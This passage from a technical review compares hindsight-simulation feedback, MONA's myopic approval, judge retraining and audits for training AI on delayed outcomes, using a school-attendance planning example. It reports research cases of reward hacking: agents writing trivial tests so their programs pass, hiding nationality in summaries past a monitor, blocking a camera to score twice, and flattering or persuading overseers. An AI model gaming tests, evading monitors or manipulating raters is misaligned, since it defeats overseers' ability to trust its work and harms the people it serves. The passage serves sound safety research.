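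### When a simulator's errors are harmless

A simulator of school attendance would make many mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that these needn't matter, because they are independent of what the AI told the user and so give the AI no incentive to distort anything. They tested a weaker simulator by using Llama-2-7B as the world model for its own training. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

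The argument is right about style but too optimistic about errors in general. Let d(x) be the decision a user makes after reading text x, u(d) the true value of that decision and e(d) the simulator's error about it. If the rating follows the simulated outcome, the text's score is

u(d(x)) + e(d(x))

Two texts that lead to the same decision get the same score even if they sound different, so a confident tone helps the policy only if it changes what the user does. But the policy can still gain by steering users toward decisions that the simulator overrates. Thousands of comparisons average out the simulator's random errors but not its systematic ones.

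For example, suppose a television's product description omits the resolution, and 20% of such televisions have 8K. Buying the cheapest one is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A simulator that uses 60% instead would value it at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than buying nothing. Training would then teach the chatbot to talk customers into buying products with incomplete descriptions, even though the simulator has no access to the conversation. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes this as a familiar weakness of training in simulation, where policies often overfit to the simulator's quirks and then do badly in the real world.

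RLHS shows that ending a simulation after N steps causes an error of at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. A longer simulation reduces this error, but the bound doesn't account for an inaccurate simulator.

The shopping task was also easy to simulate, because the outcome was an entry in a product table. No such table exists for a plan whose effects nobody knows yet. A rater who could consult the product table before rating would have caught most of the false claims without any simulation, so comparing immediate feedback with hindsight can't separate the benefit of seeing an outcome from the benefit of having correct product information.

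Independence also requires that what the AI writes be clearly separate from what happens afterwards. A television's resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot claims, so the simulator doesn't need the conversation. But an attendance plan is both the AI's message and the thing the schools carry out, so the simulator has to read it, and the plan's tone can then affect the simulation. If the simulator had been trained on the archive of old plans, it would favour confident ones, and the rater would mistake a forecast swayed by tone for an actual outcome.

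The developer could have another model reduce each plan to a plain list of measures, such as 20 home visits a week, and give the simulator only the list. This would remove the tone, but the list could still promise home visits that no school has the staff to make, much like the unrealistic studies in Si and colleagues' research ideas. Style can also influence the raters, because in RLHS they compare the two conversations as well as the outcomes. When two stores' products turn out equally well, raters can still choose one store for its pleasant manner.

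Using real consequences avoids the simulator's errors. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for asking users again after they have followed the advice, because a rating given at the time can mislead when the consequences come later. For agents, *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that scores each recorded action twice, once as usual and once with its result included. If the action is a command to take an apple from a cabinet, the second scoring includes the message that the agent has picked it up. That result arrives immediately, so the method helps with long chains of steps but not with a year's delay.

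Adding hindsight to a step scorer doesn't guarantee better training. In *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), researchers continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter agent that already solved 77 of 128 test tasks. After six updates, it solved 70 when the scorer was given the final outcome and 72 when it wasn't. This was a single short run, and in the hindsight condition only 7 of 96 groups of attempts had any differences in reward to learn from, so the experiment may have missed a useful effect.

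### Rewarding each step by a forecast

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) addresses a different failure. Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief or adds a confident sentence to a plan. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

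An agent that advises a school district all year could do the latter. In September it might recommend that schools record latecomers as present, and in June it would earn a reward for the lower absence count. An evaluator who received only the June figure, real or simulated, would score this advice highly. A head teacher who rated the recommendation itself in September would see that it does nothing to bring pupils to school.

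MONA drops all later rewards from the training goal. In situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice, the developer cuts each recorded episode into single steps before the update, so a reward in June can't reinforce a choice made in September. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. The approval does the job of a critic's forecast, and no later result corrects it during the update.

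Theorem 3.1 in the paper describes how this affects the agent's incentives, and its proof uses a diagram of what influences what. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path runs from its action through that quantity to a reward it is optimizing. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward, while under MONA they run only through the state the action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

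The approval is on that list, so the theorem leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate whoever gives it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of an action that makes a human rater believe it will turn out well. They also say that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy and needs other methods for single-step hacks. MONA allows the agent to explain its action before the overseer scores it, but they note that this makes single-step hacking more likely.

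The theorem describes incentives and doesn't guarantee behaviour. An agent might still carry out the first half of a trick because that half happens to look good by itself. Looking further ahead doesn't always help either. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that considers only the first reward chooses the first path and ends with 91. An agent that considers the first two rewards compares −9 with 9, chooses the second path and ends with −91. MONA co-author David Lindner told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that the team had found no satisfying set of assumptions that would give strong guarantees.

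### Writing one's own tests

In one experiment, the agent, based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, worked on a programming problem in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which a language model scored for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote a program and was rewarded for passing those same tests. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the agent to program badly at the start to leave room for improvement during training.

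With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to make the second step easy. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate tests the agent never received. The MONA agent, trained with the same scorer, had a lower measured reward, but its programs did much better on those tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

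Filan questioned how much of this was due to MONA. If the scorer checks only correctness, ten copies of a trivial test score as well as ten varied tests, so the agent has no reason to prefer the varied ones. Lindner replied that the language model scorer probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason the agent kept writing them. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests, but the incentive to write comprehensive ones seems to have come from an accidental preference in the judge. That preference was useful here, but a preference for confident prose would have shaped the agent's work just as directly.

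### When outcomes leak back into the approval

In another experiment, the agent summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it in 70% of cases. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

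Ordinary training raised the agent's score above the best possible without using nationality. The summaries conveyed nationality in a form the monitor didn't detect, and changing only the nationality in an application changed the agent's decisions. The MONA agent scored at about that limit, and its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

The researchers then changed the source of the approval. A frozen model, which was no longer learning, read each summary and made the decision, and the researchers used the reward from that decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still limited to one step at a time, yet the hidden use of nationality came back. The agent could no longer learn to coordinate its summaries with its own later decisions, but it learned to influence the frozen model's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems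 good to the overseer, not on the consequences of carrying it out.

They rank the ways of producing the approval from most to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | What limits it |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects good steps the overseer couldn't follow up |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Misses merits the overseer doesn't recognise |
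| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee a high score and not reveal that a trick produces it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick unknowingly |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the task for real | The same as ordinary training |

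They expect the second option to be right in many cases. RLHS is closest to the fourth, with the user in place of the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues cite the loan result as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail.

The example doesn't apply to every use of hindsight. The frozen model's reward measured agreement with biased decisions, so the agent was rewarded for what the researchers wanted to exclude. The agent exploited a flaw in the definition of a good outcome. If the definition had been complete, summaries that led to better outcomes would have been better summaries. The result shows the risk of using outcome measures that leave out something important, such as an absence count when schools can change how they record absence.

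### Approval from a learned model

The overseer in these proposals is often ideal. In MONA's third experiment, an agent on a small grid earns reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. When random noise was added to the approval, the agent still behaved as intended at a range of planning horizons. But a judge that prefers confident writing has a systematic bias, and Lindner told Filan that random noise is fairly benign and that systematic bias might be a bigger problem.

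In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with learned classifiers. The first two rows come from the results that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the last row is Heath's best run.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
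| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval prevented the trick, but the agent also mostly failed at the task, which left it few chances to cheat. Heath trained for 1,536 steps in that run, compared with about a million in the original, so with longer training the agent might have learned either to do the task or to cheat. His approval score also subtracted a classifier's estimate of the probability that the agent was cheating. The classifier needs labelled examples of the trick, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise it.

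### Which incentive to remove

Judging an AI's actions with hindsight removes an incentive for it to mislead the person forecasting their results. Judging with foresight removes an incentive to manipulate those results, as long as they don't affect the AI's reward later. Each method leaves the other incentive in place, so the better choice depends on which incentive the AI can act on.

MONA does not protect against confident writing in a single attendance plan, because there is no later step from which a reward could flow back. Lindner described ordinary training on human ratings as "kind of MONA already", because developers usually optimize one response at a time. On this view, the immediate-feedback chatbots in RLHS show what one-step training can produce when the approver is easy to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues could fairly answer that a customer who can't see the product table is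 a poor overseer. They recommend combining MONA with help for overseers, such as AI assistance in finding flaws, and making each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

Hindsight is the stronger option when the AI's words are separate from the facts that determine the result, as in shopping, and when the outcome measure is hard to manipulate. It also helps when raters lack information that the outcome will reveal. These advantages shrink if the simulator has to read the AI's own account of what will happen.

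MONA is more useful for an agent that acts for months and can influence how others measure its success. It works best when an overseer can look at each step and tell whether it makes sense. Its drawback is losing good strategies that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at first and later proved brilliant. Partly for this reason, they don't recommend MONA for today's systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

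Judging steps by foresight doesn't always become safer as the overseer's forecasts improve. Filan pointed out that an overseer won't reward a trick if they don't notice that it will lead to a high score, or if they understand how the agent will get that score. The danger is an overseer who correctly predicts the high score without seeing how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this combination unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

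The same thing could happen in a school district. Suppose the agent proposes paying a contractor for each percentage point by which recorded absence falls. An experienced official might correctly predict that the figure will drop and approve the proposal without knowing whether the contractor will visit families or reclassify absences. Simulating the contract would help only if the simulator modelled how schools record absences.

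## Checking the judge against new outcomes during training

An overseer's forecast or a simulated result can stay wrong until someone compares it with what happened. If training lasts for years, the real results of early plans arrive while the policy is still writing later ones, and the developer can use those results to correct the judge.

### When every plan sounds confident

In the archive of 1,000 old plans, 67% of the confident ones succeeded and 25% of the hesitant ones did, so the judge learned to add 0.42 to a plan's score for sounding confident. Suppose training a policy against that judge changes only its tone, so that all its plans sound confident. The schools carry out 1,000 of these plans, and 500 succeed. A judge fitted to the new results scores a confident plan at 0.50, so it no longer overrates such plans. Even 50 results would be enough for the developer to notice the mistake,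 because the success rate would have a standard error of 7 percentage points and the drop from 67% is 17 points.

Retraining stops the judge from overrating plans for their tone, but it can't make tone informative again. In the archive, a plan's tone was evidence about its planner. Now every plan has the same tone, so a judge that uses only tone has to score them all 0.50. To tell plans apart, it has to do the harder work of assessing their substance.

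If the developer adds the new results to the archive instead of replacing it, confident plans have 900 successes out of 1,600 and hesitant ones 100 out of 400. The scores become 0.56 and 0.25, so the premium falls only from 0.42 to 0.31. A judge fitted to the new plans alone has no hesitant plans to learn from, so its score for one will depend on where it started, including any bias toward confidence left over from pretraining. The developer could test whether tone matters by rewriting a random half of the new plans in a hesitant tone before the schools receive them. If tone doesn't affect what the schools do, both halves will succeed about equally often, which is direct evidence that the premium should be zero.

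### Signals that are cheap to fake

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied the same problem in people who know how a rule will judge them. A student's success at school correlates with the number of books in the parents' home. If a school used that number to decide admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The paper's model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant can then change his features at some cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he will make any change that costs less than 2 and gets him accepted.

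Jury can allow for this when faking is expensive in a predictable way. If 2 units of cost buy 100 books, Jury can raise the threshold by 100. Raising the threshold doesn't help with tone, because a language model can write a confident plan as easily as a hesitant one, so anyone can clear any threshold.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming, which changes only a judge's prediction, from improvement, which also makes the real outcome better. They prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome. In their analysis, a rule can also encourage improvement by rewarding a feature with no effect of its own, if people find it easiest to change that feature together with one that matters. Rewarding plans that sound sure about the school buses would produce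 better plans if the easiest way to sound sure were to check the bus contract, but a language model usually finds it easier to leave out the doubt.

### When repeated retraining settles

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it will meet later. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a customer it expects to default, which makes default more likely. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once people respond to the model. For attendance plans, θ describes the judge, and D(θ) contains the plans written by a policy trained against that judge, along with their results. Retraining then chooses

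θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average error on D(θₜ)

A judge is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same judge again.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. Here ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes with the data and the parameters, and γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around the best parameters. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one example, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

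A policy trained against a neural judge probably doesn't meet the conditions. A neural network's error, plotted against its weights, doesn't form a single steep bowl, and a small change in the judge can change the policy a lot, especially under GRPO, which can magnify slight differences in score. So the attendance plans might cycle too. Once the retrained judge stops rewarding confidence, the policy may go back to hedging about schools it is unsure of. Confident plans will then succeed more often than hesitant ones, so the next judge will reward confidence and the policy will drop its caveats again.

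Keeping several judges is one way to avoid these conditions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider a learner that picks at random among the models from all its past rounds. If the learner's average error over those rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, this random mixture becomes stable, however the data respond to it.

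A judge can be stable without being useful. In the example, a judge that gives every plan 0.50 is stable because half of the plans that result from using it succeed. More generally, a stable model can be far from the one with the lowest error after deployment (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021, *Outside the Echo Chamber*).

A more encouraging result concerns predictions that affect the outcome itself, as when a video platform promotes whatever it expects people to watch. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome is αf\* + βf, where f is the current prediction and f\* is a signal the model can't influence, such as a video's quality. With a penalty δ on large predictions, each round of retraining gives

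fₜ₊₁ = (αf\* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

If |β| < 1 + δ, the initial prediction fades and what remains is proportional to f\*. Even a weak signal survives strong feedback if the penalty is large enough. But the proof assumes that every kind of input keeps appearing in the data, which is no longer true once the policy stops writing hesitant plans.

### One correction per delay

These theorems measure time in rounds of retraining, and a round with attendance plans takes a year. The judge's distance from the stable point falls below a tenth of its starting value after four years if each round halves it, and after 22 years if each round shrinks it by only 10%.

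More data per round can partly make up for having few rounds. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) compares deploying an updated model after every new data point with a lazy approach that gathers many data points between deployments. It finds that the lazy approach reaches the same precision with far fewer deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also aims to limit deployments. A school district would also want fewer, larger rounds, since trying plans in 200 schools at once takes no longer than trying them in 20.

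Starting new plans every week would bring in weekly results after the first year, but each result would describe the policy from a year earlier. If the policy learns a new way to impress the judge in January, the first evidence against it arrives the following January. The policy keeps changing, so the data depend on earlier judges as well as the current one. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) shows that retraining can still converge when a population responds gradually like this, again under conditions on how strongly it responds.

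The developer can't shorten the year-long wait for outcomes but can limit how much the policy changes during it. A sensible limit depends on how long the developer can train the policy against a fixed judge before the judge's scores become unreliable.

### How much training a fixed judge can withstand

The first careful measurements came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. Its judgments supplied the training data for smaller reward models, which then served as judges. They measured how far training had moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same texts. With d as the square root of that divergence, the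 true score followed

- d(α − βd) when the judge picked the best of n answers
- d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the judge. In both cases the true score rises and then falls while the judge's score keeps rising. For best-of-n selection, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger judges and more training data delayed the fall, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

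Gao and colleagues also estimated how much refreshing the judge would help. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stretches, with a new judge for each, their formula predicts an extra true score of βd log k. Going from one judge to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, but if results arrive once a year, the first step takes one extra year and the second takes two more.

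They assumed that α and β stay the same for every new judge. Under that assumption, refreshing the judge can't repair any loss already in α. They included in α the loss from features that share a cause with quality, such as answer length when informative answers tend to be long. Confident tone in the archive is another such feature. But the assumption doesn't hold in the example, because a judge retrained on plans that are all confident stops rewarding confidence.

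*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse, so removing one stylistic feature at a time may not be a good way to fix a judge.

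Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth fitted this pattern closely. The formula implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Beyond that, the policy moves further than the evidence can support. Data also have steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

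The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, but the result of one attendance plan is evidence about similar plans. It also assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing anything about the answers' quality. It doesn't cover a developer who uses the judge's current scores to decide what to test, who may do better.

### Testing the proposals a judge likes best

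Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that approach in LM2LM, a system described in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how a small language model is trained, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The real outcome, called the gain, is how much the change lowers the small model's prediction error compared with a standard recipe.

Measuring every gain would cost too much. One run with a 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 hours on a B200, a current graphics processor (GPU). Reinforcement learning with 100 updates, 32 situations per update and 8 proposals per situation would require 25,600 runs. That comes to about 1.15 million GPU-hours, or more than $16 million.

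The researchers therefore used a frozen language model, GPT-6-sol, as the judge. It reads a proposal together with records of past experiments and predicts the gain, and that prediction is the main part of the reward. The average real gain of the policy's proposals splits into

average predicted gain + average of (real gain − predicted gain)

Training raises the first term but uses no information about the second, so the sum can stay the same or fall if the policy moves toward proposals that the judge overrates.

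LM2LM corrects the judge as follows:

1. Run 100 experiments and give the judge the records.
2. Train the policy on the judge's predictions for a while.
3. Carry out about 30 to 40 of the current policy's proposals, chosen from those the judge rates highest.
4. Add the measured gains to the judge's records and continue training.

The main run had 96 training steps, with checks after steps 16, 40 and 64, and used 200 real experiments in all. The judge's parameters stayed fixed throughout, and only the records it could read changed.

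For comparison, the researchers trained another policy against a judge that kept its first 100 records throughout. They tested both judges by carrying out proposals for small models and training budgets missing from both judges' records. At step 16, the judge with fixed records ordered 72% of proposal pairs correctly. By step 128, in an extended run, it ordered only 37% correctly, which is worse than chance. The similarity between predicted and real advantages, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, fell from 0.69 to −0.42, so training was by then pushing the policy away from the better proposals. The judge with updated records still ordered 61% of pairs correctly at step 128.

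The two policies had diverged, so the judges were scoring different proposals. The researchers therefore also scored the updated system's proposals with both sets of records. At step 128, accuracy was 44% with the original records and 61% with the updated ones, so the gain came from the new records themselves.

How the developer chose experiments also mattered. The table gives the average gain, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, for three versions that each used 200 real runs.

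| Records given to the judge | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 100 at the start, 100 from top-rated checks | 17.06 |
| 200 at the start, the extra 100 chosen at random | 14.76 |
| 100 at the start, 100 from randomly chosen checks | 10.84 |

Surprisingly, random checks during training did worse than random records at the start. Lin and colleagues trace this to two kinds of proposal. One changed how much text certain models process between updates. The judge predicted that this would help, but it did harm. Top-rated checking ran seven such proposals in its first batch, and five made the model worse. The judge then scored the idea lower, and its share of the policy's proposals for those models fell from a peak of 45% to 8%. The first random batch included no such proposals, so the judge kept rewarding the idea until the second batch exposed the problem. Even then the policy was slow to change, and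 the idea's share peaked at 80% before it fell.

In the other case, a random check happened to test an unusual replacement for part of the attention mechanism, and the change worked on that one task. After reading the record, the judge began to favour the idea in general. By step 96, the replacement made up 53% of the proposals for one family of test models, although it did harm there on average.

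LM2LM did well overall. GPT-6-sol, given 300 records to read, reached a gain of 6.15 when it wrote the proposals itself. But LM2LM's average gain depends heavily on one family of models. Without that family, its gain is 4.42, compared with at most 3.09 for any alternative, and in another family its proposals made the models slightly worse. The paper's error estimates for the judges cover variation between test cases, not between training runs, so some of the difference between 17.06 and 14.76 could be due to chance.

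The experiment shows a judge drifting under optimization, but it does not isolate the effect of style. Lin and colleagues describe mistakes about which changes work, not a tendency to overrate well-written proposals. Real results should expose that tendency in the same way, since the outcome of a training run doesn't depend on how someone described it, but the experiment didn't test this.

Attendance plans would also be harder to check. All the experiments in the main run took about two weeks of computing in total, while three rounds of checks on attendance plans would take three years. The results would also be noisier. Five bad results out of seven were enough to change the judge's prediction, but if seven plans each have an even chance of success, at least five will fail by chance 23% of the time.

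### Plans that nobody carries out

Checking only top-rated proposals can show where the judge scores too high, but not where it scores too low. Suppose a district carries out only plans that score above 0.5. A hesitantly written plan scores 0.25, so the district rejects it and never learns whether it would have worked. Even if such plans improved until 70% of them would succeed, the judge would keep scoring them at 0.25.

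Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples, since a bank observes repayment only on loans it makes, and an employer observes job performance only for people it hires.

Retraining can make the error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that is easy to adapt to plans. Every plan would succeed, but 90% are hesitant and 10% are confident. The judge has a single parameter θ, which can't be negative. It gives confident plans log-odds of success of θ and hesitant plans −θ, so raising one score lowers the other. If the judge were trained on results for all plans, the best value would be θ = 0. But if θ starts even slightly above zero and the district carries out only the plans with the higher score, all the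 results come from successful confident plans. Without anyone gaming the judge or changing the plans, retraining then pushes θ as high as it can go, and the judge predicts almost certain failure for hesitant plans.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. The corrections commonly give extra weight to kinds of cases that are rare in the data, which can't help when a kind never appears. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts' decisions where the experts consistently agree. This would be risky for attendance plans, because experts might all reject hesitantly worded ones.

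Differences between decision-makers may be more useful. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case rejected by one person might have gone to someone who would have accepted it. If several districts receive similar plans and choose by different standards, some hesitantly worded plans will get a trial. The method doesn't help if every district uses the same judge.

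Valdrighi and colleagues instead train the judge for the worst case. For each rejected plan, the developer states the lowest and highest plausible chance of success, and training minimizes an upper limit on the error across that range. There is a limit to how far the resulting judge can differ from one trained on every plan's result, and that limit grows with the share of plans rejected and the width of the ranges. In a lending simulation, the method performed nearly as well as training with every result.

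The most direct remedy is to carry out a random sample of the rejected plans. If the district rejects 400 and tries 20 of them, the success rate it measures will have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 70% from 25%. The drawback is that the district must carry out some plans it expects to fail. LM2LM's random checks also show that a judge can give too much weight to a single lucky result.

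### Correcting a reward after the fact

Developers can also use late results to correct a reward the policy has already received. They give a plan a provisional reward on the day the policy writes it, then revise that reward as evidence comes in, perhaps after six weeks and again after a year. Some safety researchers expect this to become normal practice because it keeps training fast while still using long-term results. But it would also strengthen the incentive MONA was designed to remove, by teaching the policy to aim for results many months away.

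In the simplest version, the developer makes a second update when the result arrives, using the difference between the result and the provisional reward. If the judge gave a plan 0.8 and plans like it succeed half the time, the correction averages −0.3. This would cancel the undeserved credit if the policy hadn't changed. After a year of training it has, so the developer has to weight the correction by the plan's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens 1% less probability, the weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and the correction is negligible.

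The developer could go back to a saved copy of the policy and repeat the year's training with corrected rewards, but this doubles the computation. Using the result to correct the judge takes less computation, and the corrected judge then scores what the policy is writing now.

Some methods update the judge without any new outcomes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model on its original comparisons, giving more weight to texts that the current policy is likely to generate. This improved results in summarization and chatbot training. In the attendance example, the archive contains 200 confident plans that failed, and giving them more weight could in principle lower the score for confidence. But new three-page plans rarely resemble archived ones, so a handful of old plans would get nearly all the weight.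 Reweighting also can't supply information missing from the text, such as an old planner's knowledge of the town.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal activity so that it can adapt as the policy changes. This may help it detect when the policy starts exploiting a pattern, but checking whether the new plans work still requires real outcomes.

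### Keeping some results out of training

The developer may prefer to withhold some late results from both the policy and the judge and use them only to decide whether to deploy or withdraw a system. Such an audit needs far fewer cases than training does, so it can devote far more resources to each one. It can also wait longer for the outcome.

Safety researchers disagree about how much passing an audit proves. Optimists argue that a policy that trained on one-week ratings and still does well on one-year results has probably learned something better than how to please raters, because it never trained on the one-year results. Sceptics reply that developers keep the training methods that pass audits and drop those that fail, so the audit also selects for whatever passes it. And if the audit consists of people's opinions a year later, a policy that has learned to impress people may pass for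 the wrong reason. Optimists answer that choosing among a few systems once a year is a very weak form of training.

To estimate the effect of that selection, suppose a developer audits four equally good policies on 100 plans each, and half of all plans succeed. Each measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the best of the four will look about 5 points better than it is, on average. With ten policies, the exaggeration is about 8 points. Auditing another 100 plans from the winning policy would correct it, but the outcomes would take another year.

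Reserving results leaves fewer for training, but the loss may be small. If a district finishes 100 plans a year and reserves 50, the upper limit on the policy's gain falls by about 7%, according to Aouad and colleagues' formula with p = 1 and each result counted as one comparison. The 50 reserved plans are enough to notice that confident plans now succeed half the time instead of two thirds of the time. They need to be a random sample of all the plans the policy writes, because an audit limited to plans the judge approved would miss the good plans it rejected.

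## Outcomes that persuasion can change

Fresh results can correct a critic that overrates confident plans, but only if the confident tone doesn't change the results. Suppose the school district stops counting absences and calls a plan a success if the school keeps it for a second year. When the plans are plainly worded, 50% of schools keep them. When the same plans are written in a confident tone, 60% keep them, because more head teachers believe the plan is working. A critic that scores the confident plans 0.6 and the plain ones 0.5 is now accurate, but a policy that learns from it will still learn to sound confident.

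Training on outcomes can therefore teach persuasion even with a perfect critic or no critic at all, because tone here influences the outcome itself. In the archive of old plans, by contrast, the judge mispredicted an outcome that tone didn't affect.

### Quality and belief

Write the measured outcome of plan a as

Y(a) = Q(a) + B(a) + ε

Q(a) is the average result the plan's measures would produce if the plan were worded plainly. B(a) is the average change caused by what the text leads people to believe, and ε is luck, which averages zero. In the example, Q is 0.5 for both versions, while B is 0 for the plain version and 0.1 for the confident one.

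Training on Y raises the sum of Q and B, so the policy shifts toward raising whichever is easier. That may be B, since firmer wording may be enough to raise it, while raising Q may take knowledge of the town's buses and families.

More data removes only ε. With 100 plans in each tone, the measured difference in renewals is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07, so the developer might not notice it. With 10,000 in each, the standard error falls to 0.007, and the policy gets a consistent reward for confidence. The methods that protect a policy from a faulty critic don't help either, because potential-based shaping, GRPO with real results and setting λ to 1 all keep training faithful to the measured outcome, which includes B.

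Rewriting a random half of the plans can distinguish misprediction from influence. In this test, the archive's 0.42 premium for confidence would disappear, but the 0.10 premium in renewals would remain.

The test doesn't show whether B is worth having. If teachers who believe in a plan make more home visits and more pupils come to school as a result, the confident tone has done some good. If the tone only persuades the head teacher to renew, the pupils gain nothing. To find out which is happening, the district needs to measure a different outcome, such as an independent count of pupils in class.

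### Who or what makes the record

Wording affects an outcome mainly through people who read the text or hear about it, so its influence depends on what those people do and who records the result.

| What makes the record | Examples | How style can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| A physical or computed measurement | Validation loss, whether a machine runs | Through people's choice of what to try and how to carry it out |
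| The conduct of third parties | Sales, citations, funding | As far as presentation influences their decisions |
| The person who received the advice | Satisfaction, retention | Directly, because that person read the advice |

The gains measured in LM2LM were reductions in validation loss, which is a model's prediction error on text held back from training. A proposal's wording can't change that loss once the experiment is fixed. Persuasion can change an absence count, even though it looks just as objective, because teachers who believe in the plan being tested can mark latecomers present.

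Third parties differ in how much they know when they act. A grant is a real event, but a funding panel usually awards it before anyone has done the work, so the decision rests on a forecast that a well-written proposal can sway. A first sale has the same weakness, while a repeat sale comes from a customer who has used the product. Researchers can try a method before citing it, but they can also cite a paper after reading little more than its abstract.

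People's reports of how advice turned out depend on what they have found out. The hindsight ratings in RLHS worked because buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. A head teacher who has read a persuasive plan but has no attendance figures to compare it with may still be satisfied a year later.

### Training on users' approval

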